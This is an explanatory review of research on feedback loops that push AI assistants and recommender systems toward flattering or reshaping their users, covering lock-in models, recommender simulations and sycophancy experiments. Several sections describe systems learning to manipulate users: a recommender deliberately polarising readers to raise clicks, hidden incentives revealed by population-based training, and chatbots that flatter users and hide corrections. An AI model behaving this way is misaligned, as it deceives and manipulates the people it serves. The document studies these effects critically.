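The first rule describes how users choose. In round *t*, the model produces answers with probabilities *p*ₜ(*x*). A list of numbers φ(*x*), scaled to length 1, describes the features of each answer, and a preference vector *w*ₜ, of length at most 1, describes what users like. The reward of an answer is the inner product *r*ₜ(*x*) = ⟨*w*ₜ, φ(*x*)⟩, which is large when the answer's features point the same way as the preferences. Users see *K* answers and pick one, with probability

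$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{\tau r_t(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau r_t(x_j)}}$$

The sharpness τ controls how reliably raters pick the answer with the highest reward. With two answers and τ = 1, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

The second rule describes retraining. The developer trains the next model on a mixture, in which a fraction η consists of answers that users picked and the rest is reference data, meaning data that does not depend on the current model or on users it has influenced. The new probabilities are

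$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\, H_t(x)\, p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\, q(x)$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the answer's share of the reference data, and *H*ₜ(*x*) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower its share of the rest:

$$H_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{e^{\tau r_t(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{\tau r_t(x_i)}}\right]$$

where the average runs over the other *K* − 1 answers that users might see beside *x*. The factor *H* is above 1 for answers that users pick more often than the model offers them. With very many candidates, it approaches *e*^(τ*r*) divided by the average of *e*^(τ*r*) over the model's answers. This is the RLHF solution from the previous section with λ = 1/τ and the latest model as the starting point.

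The third rule moves the preferences towards the new model's average output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\, w_t + \beta\, \bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Here φ̄ is the mean of the feature vectors, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. If the drift rate β is 0.1, each round moves preferences a tenth of the way to the average output.

Without reference data (η = 1), the model's answer probabilities can stop changing only when all the answers it still gives have the same reward. Each answer has a possible end state in which the model gives only that answer and users' preferences match it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that if an answer is already dominant enough and preferences are close enough to it, the system converges to that state, with the share of all other answers shrinking geometrically to zero. They call this "winner lock-in". Which answer wins depends on where the system starts,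 and the users end up content with it.

With enough reference data, the system has a single end state and reaches it from any starting point. The condition they prove is

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

At τ = 1, this condition requires η below about 0.003, so at least about 99.7% of the training data must be reference data. This is a worst-case bound, and much less reference data can be enough.

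### Image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues tried this with real generative models and simulated users. They used an image generator pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The users initially preferred only airplanes. In each round the generator made 10,000 images, the users selected 5,000, and the generator trained on those. With τ = 5, β = 0.01 and no reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class instead.

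With 90% reference data, drawn evenly from the ten classes, the output stayed close to uniform for all 20 rounds, whichever class the users preferred at first. This mix was far outside the proven guarantee, which at τ = 5 holds only when fewer than one image in ten billion is user-selected. With 50% reference data, airplanes settled at around 50% of the output, five times their share of the reference set.

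The text results were similar but less clear. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote news items in four categories for simulated readers who preferred sports. Without reference data, sports made up over 90% of its output by the tenth round. When the team trained it only on evenly balanced reference data, its output was still unbalanced, and each category's share fluctuated between rounds.

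The reference data need not be a uniform sample. Wei and colleagues give a method for choosing the cheapest set that should keep chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. With images, they wanted each of four classes to stay above 8% of the output. All four fell short when a uniform set made up half the training data. Their designed set kept all four above the minimum with only a third of the data, and it cost only slightly more. With text, they aimed for 15% world news and got 14%.

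These experiments show that real, imperfect training can follow the equations. They provide no evidence about people, because a formula determined how the preferences changed. None of the runs involved agreement.

### An example with two answers

The café owner's example can be modelled with two answers, praise (agreement) and the correction about the missing wages, which have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the assistant agrees 80% of the time, and there are many candidates and no reference data. Suppose also that the raters' gap *g*, the reward for correction minus the reward for agreement, starts at 0.1. With τ = 1, raters then prefer the correction in 52.5% of direct comparisons.

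Each round then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(−*g*). If preferences never change, the odds after *t* rounds are 4*e*^(−0.1*t*), which fall below 1 once *t* exceeds ln 4/0.1, or 13.9. After 14 rounds, the correction is more likely than agreement, and its probability keeps rising.

Now let preferences drift with β = 0.1. In the first round, agreement falls from 80% to 78.4%, just as before. But the assistant's average output still leans heavily towards agreement, by 78.4% to 21.6%, a difference of −0.567 on the scale of the raters' gap. The new gap is therefore

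$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.567) = 0.033$$

In the second round the gap becomes −0.026. Raters now slightly favour agreement, and every later round increases it.

| Round | Agreement, fixed preferences | Agreement, β = 0.1 | Raters' gap, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | +0.100 |
| 1 | 78.4% | 78.4% | +0.033 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 77.8% | −0.026 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 81.6% | −0.181 |
| 10 | 59.5% | 94.8% | −0.436 |
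| 14 | 49.7% | 99.3% | −0.618 |

By round 14, raters pick the agreeable answer in 65% of direct comparisons, up from 47.5% at the start. Selection compounds from round to round, so the assistant's 99% agreement rate may make this change seem larger than it is. A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would see agreement fall.

The outcome depends on whether raters' choices move the assistant towards correction faster than its answers move the raters towards agreement. With β = 0.01, correction still prevails, but it doesn't overtake agreement until round 36. With β = 0.02, agreement falls to 71%, but the gap changes sign in the tenth round and agreement prevails. Sharper choices favour whichever answer raters prefer at the outset. With τ = 10 and β = 0.1, correction overtakes agreement in the second round and stays ahead, because the assistant changes before the raters have had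 time to. This corresponds to a weak KL penalty of λ = 0.1 in RLHF. Strong optimisation amplifies whatever raters favour at the time, which in this case is correction.

Wei and colleagues found that drift in their image runs mainly changed how quickly lock-in happened and didn't change which class won. Faster drift even delayed lock-in, because users who liked airplanes saw a mixed output at first and became less particular. The result differs from the two-answer example because the starting points differ. Their generator began with roughly equal shares of ten classes, so no rival class was common enough to pull users away from airplanes. In the two-answer example, the assistant starts out giving the answer that raters like less four times as often as the one they prefer. A developer who starts from a model that agrees too much, like several of the open models in the previous section, is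 closer to the two-answer example.

The lock-in theorem also does not apply to this example, because it requires agreement to start above 87.5% and preferences to be near agreement already. Lock-in is certain under those conditions, but the theorem does not rule it out from other starting points.

Reference data can change the result. Suppose it contains equal amounts of agreement and correction. If the reference data makes up more than a third of the training data, the only end state is an even split between the two. At 10%, there are two stable end states, with agreement at about 91% or about 9%, and the system in the example goes to the higher one. This one-third threshold is well below the 99.7% in the general guarantee.

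The content of the reference data matters as much as the quantity. When half the training data is reference data, the assistant ends up agreeing about 14% of the time if 20% of the reference answers agree, and about 86% of the time if 80% do. A single end state is predictable, but it is only as good as the reference set. Suitable reference data might include advice that experts wrote without seeing the assistant's answers. Thumbs-up clicks from its regular users would not qualify, however many the developer collected.

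### How the result depends on the assumptions

The drift rule assumes that people come to like whatever they see, at the same rate whether it helps or harms them. If the café owner opens her second café because of the praise and loses money, her preferences in this model still move towards praise. People may instead tire of flattery. If raters moved away from the assistant's average output as fast as they approach it in the example, the correction would overtake agreement in the sixth round instead of losing. Wei and colleagues describe variants in which the response levels off, depends on how similar the output is to existing tastes, or varies randomly with what each user happens to see. In all of these variants, people still move towards what they see. Finding out which way real users move takes experiments that follow people for weeks.

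The model also uses a single preference vector for all raters, though some may hardly use the assistant and others may have firm views about bad business plans. Wei and colleagues write down a version with several groups, each with its own drift rate, but leave analysing it to future work. In the two-answer example, suppose half the raters never change and the other half drift at β = 0.1. The average gap then takes four rounds to change sign instead of two, but raters on average still come to prefer the agreeable answer.

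The model has no memory of original standards either. At β = 0.1, the starting preferences retain a weight of 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens if some part of people's responses never depends on the model. Let people's average response to an item *x* be α*f**(*x*) + *bf*ₜ(*x*), where *f** is a stable signal such as the item's quality, *f*ₜ is the current model's prediction, and *b* is the strength of the model's influence. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

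$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

If δ is large enough that |*b*| < 1 + δ, the effect of the starting model fades and the predictions become proportional to *f**. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that lock-in is inevitable. If part of people's ratings keeps tracking whether advice was sound, repeated training might recover that part despite a strong influence in the other direction. But this depends on two conditions that may not hold for agreement. First, the stable part of people's ratings could itself be a liking for praise, and retraining would then converge on that. Second, Hardt's update fits a new predictor to the responses each round, whereas the model of Wei and colleagues multiplies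 the previous model's probabilities, so small advantages accumulate. If raters in the two-answer example also felt a constant pull back to their original gap of 0.1, that pull would have to be more than ten times as strong as the pull of the assistant's output to stop complete agreement from sustaining itself.

Hardt reaches a similarly hopeful result for language models that train on a mixture of fresh human text and their own output. With any constant share of fresh text, the model converges to the human distribution. If that share is 10%, about half of the initial difference is gone after seven rounds. His calculation doesn't include users selecting the outputs they like, and that selection is why 10% was too little in the two-answer example.

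### A parallel loop in beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and language models may reinforce one another's opinions until a whole population confidently holds a false belief. In its mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults the AI, which bases its estimate on the people's stated beliefs.

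The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. If the café owner tells an assistant that owners needn't count their own wages, and the assistant learns this from her and thousands like her, she may later hear it back and take it for independent confirmation. She then states it with more confidence, and the assistant learns from that as well. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to converge on the truth when

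$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, lock-in requires each weight to be only a little more than 0.1. The formula can make lock-in look easier than it is in a large population, because an AI that learns from millions of people gives each of them very little weight. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

The team then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy acted as an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, the opinions started spread out and converged near one end of the scale. But the agents had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and since they were all the same model, they may have shared a leaning that had little to do with the feedback loop.

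Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a public site over roughly a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If new versions carry users' earlier opinions back to them, variety should start to decline faster when the site switches versions. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

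The overall trends were less consistent. On the main measure, variety declined over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The authors call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain what caused the drops. Users may bring different tasks to a new version, for example. Message variety is also an indirect measure of step 3 of the suspected loop, because people can talk about fewer subjects and still be just as willing to hear that they are wrong.

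## Simulations and experiments on recommender systems that shift their users' tastes

Recommender systems choose which videos, articles or products people see. They are usually trained on clicks, so a click on a recommended video counts as a success. But watching the video may also change what the person clicks on next, in which case the system is learning from tastes it helped to shape. Researchers studied this kind of feedback loop in recommender systems before AI assistants were widely used.

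*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a shift can change who the users are or what interests them. A site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which corresponds to a change in the pool of raters, or it may make the remaining readers more interested in such articles, which corresponds to an induced preference shift. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be good. A collision alarm, for instance, changes its own data by helping drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

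### Side effects and rewarded influence

A recommender can change people's tastes without being rewarded for the change. Suppose a news app always shows a reader the article she is most likely to click on next. She clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so the app shows her only left-wing articles. If she gradually grows fonder of what she sees, her tastes move to the left as a side effect.

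Now suppose the app maximises her total clicks over 30 articles, and that right-wing articles irritate her. Each one she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.1, up to a maximum of 75%. If the app shows only left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, those get 0.7 clicks on average and the 23 left-wing articles that follow get 17.25, for a total of about 18. Making her more partisan now increases the reward, so training can favour it.

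Whether this pays depends on how far ahead the training counts clicks. Swapping one left-wing article for a right-wing one costs 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.04 clicks to each later left-wing article, so the swap is worthwhile only if at least eight more articles follow. Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon with a discount factor γ, which makes a click *k* steps ahead worth γ^*k* of an immediate one. With an endless supply of articles, the swap pays when

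$$0.04 \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.3$$

which means γ above about 0.88. A system that counts only the next click has γ = 0 and gains nothing from irritating her.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give a test that separates the two cases. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations have no effect on later preferences. If the real system makes a recommendation that its imaginary counterpart would not make in the same situation, it is exploiting what they call user tampering. The seven right-wing articles meet this definition, but the steady supply of left-wing articles does not, because the app would show them even if the reader's tastes never changed. The definition does not measure harm, and a side effect could change people's preferences more than tampering that looks deliberate.

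### How short-sighted learners can favour long-term influence

Krueger and colleagues showed that counting only the next click can fail to remove a recommender's reward for influencing its users. Changing users' tastes may improve the system's future scores, but a training method that never connects today's recommendation with next week's clicks will not respond to this incentive. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal it.

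They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own past choices, either defecting or cooperating in each round. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A program that counts only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms almost always learned to do so.

The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still optimized only its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores by the time of the comparison, so they survived, and selection thus introduced the longer time horizon that the designers had left out.

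Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Showing a reader an article always increased her interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of clicks than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The team wrote the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment compares training methods but can't show how real readers would react.

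As a remedy, they also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from its influence. This worked in the test games but not in the news simulation. Even where it works, it only removes the reward for changing people. It does not reward a system for keeping people as they are, which Krueger and colleagues consider an advantage because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

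### Polarising readers before pleasing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper. They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The algorithm made 30 recommendations to each reader, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five kinds of reader ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Strongly left-wing readers initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made partisan readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

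With left-wing readers, the recommender mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles during the first quarter of the session, which revealed the reader's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, although few readers clicked on them. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which the reader was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It mostly showed centrist articles to centrists, whose tastes it could not usefully change. It went through the same three phases with new readers whose click rates had not occurred in training.

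A much cruder system got similar numbers of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the harmful strategy wasn't necessary for a good score, yet repeated training kept producing it. The comparison is imperfect because random recommendations include articles from the opposing side, so the crude system also polarised its readers a little and gained clicks from doing so.

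The simulation shows that tampering can be the best strategy in a simple world where opposing views polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarisation rule on studies of social media users, but simplified it heavily. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy. The neural-network versions that large platforms would use have no such guarantee, and might settle on a harmless strategy even when a harmful one would bring more reward.

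One possible fix is to record a user's tastes at the start and reward the system for the clicks those tastes predict. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's tastes. But as Kasirzadeh and Evans note, a user who develops a real interest in politics would keep getting few political articles, because the record would be out of date. A better method has to separate changes the system caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

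### Predicting and penalising a shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that predicts how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. The method compares the predicted preferences with ones that developers consider safe, and penalises the difference during training.

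**Prediction.** A neural network learns from past sessions, which record the items each user saw and the ones she chose. It reads a session up to some point and assigns probabilities to the preferences the user might have. An assumed choice rule, much like the one in Wei and colleagues' model, converts these into the probability that she chooses each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices users actually made.

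To test a new recommender, the developer lets it choose a list, uses the network to simulate the user's choice, adds both to the session and repeats. Many runs of this simulation forecast how preferences would change. The forecast is more reliable if the past data came from a variety of recommenders, because the network is then trained on people's responses to different kinds of recommendation.

**Comparison.** Carroll and colleagues use two sets of "safe" preferences. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if the system recommended items at random, which serve as a rough stand-in for how her tastes would change without a recommender. If *x*ₜ is the item she chooses at step *t* and *u*ₜ is her preference vector, their inner product measures how much she values the item. The distance from the safe preferences is then

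$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{new}} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right]$$

This distance compares the value of her choices under the preferences the new recommender gave her with their value under the safe preferences. A large distance means she likes what she gets mainly because the recommender has changed her.

Training then maximises engagement minus a penalty proportional to each distance. Carroll and colleagues weighted each distance by one third, which makes the objective the average of three scores. These scores value the same items by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and her preferences under random recommendations.

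They tested the method on simulated users, since no one can check a real person's hidden preferences. They based the users on a theory from economics in which people partly adapt their tastes to what they expect to be available. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. They deliberately made users' choices most predictable near 270°, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences there.

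The table shows total scores for four recommenders, averaged over 1,000 sessions. "Next choice" systems maximise the immediate score, and "long run" systems maximise the score over the whole session.

| Preferences used to score the choices | Next choice, no penalty | Long run, no penalty | Next choice, penalty | Long run, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences under this recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
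| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-run system without a penalty scores best by users' current preferences, at 7.49, so a developer who measured only engagement would choose it. But the same items score −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The high engagement came from changing users' preferences until they liked what the system offered.

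The next-choice system without a penalty shifts users' tastes even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. Measured against random recommendations, its distance is 3.70 (5.71 − 2.01), compared with 8.58 for the long-run system. In this simulation, the side effect alone produced over 40% of the distance that appeared when the system was also rewarded for changing people, so removing that reward would still leave a substantial shift.

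The penalty raises the long-run system's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05, but engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop of nearly 30% slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised system also serves users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), in a simulation where tastes drift even under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no one would want a recommender that actively tries to keep people's preferences static. People can use the scores to flag a suspicious change, but they still have to decide which of a person's preferences should count.

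These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the team relied on the neural network's predictions instead, the method still ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the worst one. For a long-run system trained on simulated choices without a penalty, the network estimated a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. This is probably because a manipulative recommender takes users into situations that are rare in the past data. A developer who set a pass mark, instead of comparing systems with one another, could therefore approve a system that shifts people's tastes much more than predicted.

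Another approach limits what a system can show. Calibration, for example, keeps the mix of recommended topics or viewpoints close to a chosen target, often the user's past interests. In a simulation with 40,000 news articles, *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) found that calibration slowed the polarisation of simulated readers but left considerable room for improvement. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on calibration, found only five papers that involved human participants. In one, people reported noticing that the recommendations had become fairer only when an explanation pointed it out.

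### Whether displayed ratings change people's own ratings

Some experiments measure real people's responses to a recommender, though over minutes instead of months. They test whether the predicted rating that a site shows beside a film ("we think you would give this four stars") influences the rating that the person then gives.

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues ran three experiments with members of the film site MovieLens. In one, people re-rated films while the site showed some "predictions" that it had moved a point above or below their earlier rating. People were largely consistent when they saw no prediction, but when they saw an altered one, their new ratings tended to move towards it, and some changed from negative to positive or the reverse. In another, people rated films for the first time and again leaned towards the displayed prediction, whether or not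 it was accurate.

The participants did, however, express dissatisfaction with inaccurate predictions, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a news release about the study. Joseph Konstan, one of the leaders of the research, concluded that a system that lies can gain some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. If people react to flattery the same way, an assistant's influence might weaken with use, but that depends on whether they notice the flattery.

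People who rate a film from memory may lean on the recommender's predicted rating because they have forgotten how much they liked the film. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) therefore asked for ratings immediately after people watched or read something. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode. Some saw an invented prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, and a control group saw none.

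Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those in the high group gave the episode an average rating of 3.48 and those in the low group 2.78. The control group's average was 3.22. The difference between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for showing people a single number. The difference shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant when the instructions described the recommender as being in the early stages of development, so people's trust in the source evidently mattered.

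The timing of the prediction made no detectable difference. When people saw it only after watching, the groups shown high and low predictions still gave average ratings of 3.43 and 2.88. A prediction shown after the episode cannot have changed the experience of watching it, so the effect probably arose when people turned that experience into a rating. These experiments therefore show that a system can distort the ratings it receives without necessarily changing anyone's taste in comedy.

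The second experiment used a working recommender. Each of 197 people watched an episode of a programme they had not seen before. The team showed them the system's real prediction of their rating, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. On average, people shown the raised prediction rated the episode 0.40 stars above the real one, and people shown the lowered prediction rated it 0.12 stars below, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations between the groups. Seeing the real prediction had no detectable effect. People who saw it gave ratings 0.13 stars above it on average, compared with 0.14 for people who saw no prediction.

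To see how the effect varies within a person, the team asked 61 people to rate jokes beside predictions that were accurate or wrong by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Ratings moved roughly linearly with the error, by an average of 0.35 stars for each star. The correlation between the error and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings may have moved away from the prediction.

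Besides shifting ratings, displayed recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay, according to *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a summary of a talk at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that distorted ratings also lower the quality of later recommendations, because a recommender trains on the ratings it receives.

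This is a feedback loop, but a pull of the size measured with jokes is too weak to make errors grow. Suppose a system's prediction for a joke is one star too high. The ratings it gets back are then 0.35 stars too high on average. If it uses that average as its next prediction, the error in the ratings falls to 0.12 stars in the next round and 0.04 in the one after. By Hardt's analysis of stable signals, the error would grow only if each extra star in the prediction raised ratings by more than one star. Anchoring of this kind slows the correction of mistakes, but the loop would sustain itself only if the recommendations also changed people's underlying tastes.

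Audits, which record what a recommender shows to different accounts or beside different videos, have not settled whether that happens on real platforms. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes conflicting results for YouTube. One audit found filter bubbles, meaning a narrowing of what people see, particularly for right-leaning users. Ledwich and Zaitsev studied recommendations among 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content over radical content. Another audit found a push towards popular, mainstream videos. Even the audits that found a filter bubble measured only what the recommender showed. To show that tastes had changed, researchers would need a randomised comparison like the one that step 3 of the loop calls for.

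### From recommendations to conversations

A recommender chooses among existing items, while an assistant writes an answer for one person and can argue with them, which gives the assistant more ways to influence people. It might change the café owner's mind by praising her, giving her bad reasons or failing to mention the wages. Its influence is also harder to judge, because telling her about the wages would change her mind too, and for the better.

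The difference makes Carroll and colleagues' method hard to apply to assistants. Random recommendations are a crude but usable baseline for a news site, because a random article is still worth reading, but random answers to a question about a second café would be useless. A developer would need a different baseline, such as the preferences of similar people who used a franker assistant or none at all.

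Recommenders can also learn from every click, whereas many users of an assistant rarely rate an answer, so there is much less evidence for estimating how one person's preferences change. Some of an assistant's raters are paid annotators who may hardly use it for their own purposes. Both facts should make the loop slower and weaker for assistants than for recommenders, although the difference shrinks when developers collect implicit signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation.

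Explicit ratings do not in themselves protect against this, since the experiments with films and jokes found that a system can shift those too. Those experiments are not an exact parallel to an assistant's praise, however, because a predicted rating concerns the same thing the person is about to rate. When an assistant praises the café owner's plan, it gives an opinion of the plan, but the preference label records her opinion of the answer. The praise could still affect the label indirectly, by changing what she believes about the plan without changing how much she wants frank advice.

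The clearest difference between these recommender systems and AI assistants is the planning horizon. Standard RLHF scores one answer at a time, so it does not reward an assistant for making its users easier to please later, for example by irritating them first. If exposure to an agreeable assistant makes raters fonder of agreement, that is a side effect, but it is enough to drive the feedback loop between raters' preferences and the assistant's training.

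Developers could still reward an assistant for influencing users if they trained it on the outcome of long conversations or on whether users come back. Choosing between versions could also reward influence. Suppose a company trains several assistants on single answers and releases the one that keeps the most users over three months. Like the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this comparison can favour a version that makes people more dependent on praise, even though no version was rewarded for this in training.

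## Experiments in a single session on whether people rate agreement higher

The loop begins with raters who favour agreement (step 1), and researchers can test for that in under an hour. They randomly assign people to a chatbot that takes their side or one that doesn't, then ask for ratings. In the experiments published in 2025 and 2026, people clearly preferred agreement to criticism. But they didn't like an ordinary assistant any more when researchers made it even more agreeable.

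### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Scientific American took this to mean that a model is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user's view.

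The 49% figure is actually a difference in percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, gives the underlying rates for about 3,000 general requests for advice. Among answers that took a clear side, people endorsed the user in 39% and the models in 87% on average, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would have raised the human rate only to 58%.

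The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% because the team had picked only posts that the community judged against the poster. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% covers both sets of prompts and is roughly the average of the two gaps between models and humans.

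The rates for general advice leave out answers that took no clear side, which made up over half the answers from people and from every model. When those answers are included, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people, and explicitly objected 3% of the time, compared with 19% for people. The gap between models and people was at least as large for objections as for endorsements.

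The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who has just had a miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

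After these live chats, people who had talked to the agreeing version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

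People nevertheless preferred the agreeing chatbot. In the live chats, they rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality and had more trust in its competence and integrity. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher.

A quality gap of 0.46 points is modest compared with how much ratings varied from person to person. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the agreeing group would give a higher rating than a random one from the critical group about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 59% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36. As the earlier calculations showed, strong optimisation can turn a difference of that size into a large change in behaviour.

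The effect did not depend on people believing the advice came from AI. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the team told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated the same words higher for quality and trust than those who thought an AI had written them, but agreement swayed both groups' judgment of the quarrel about equally. Tone affected one rating, trust in the adviser's integrity. Agreement raised it by about 0.6 points when replies had a neutral style but made almost no difference when they had a warm style, so advisers who disagree may lose less trust if they do so warmly.

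These experiments compare endorsement with condemnation, so they can't show whether people like endorsement or only dislike condemnation. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, and they note that people often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval. The critical chatbot in the live chats also condemned whatever the user had done, although the team had deliberately chosen conflicts in which either side might have a case. Some of its criticism was probably undeserved, and people who marked it down for that were judging it fairly. The agreeing chatbot was closer to real products, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as it did when the team gave them the same conversations.

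### Political arguments

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the procedure. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version that validated their views and some with a version that questioned them. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

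Across the experiments, agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits.

Participants tended to see the disagreeing chatbot as highly biased and the agreeing one as unbiased, although the agreeing one had instructions to validate whatever they believed. This is a problem for developers who hope that raters will mark down sycophantic answers, because asking raters to penalise bias could make an assistant more agreeable on political questions.

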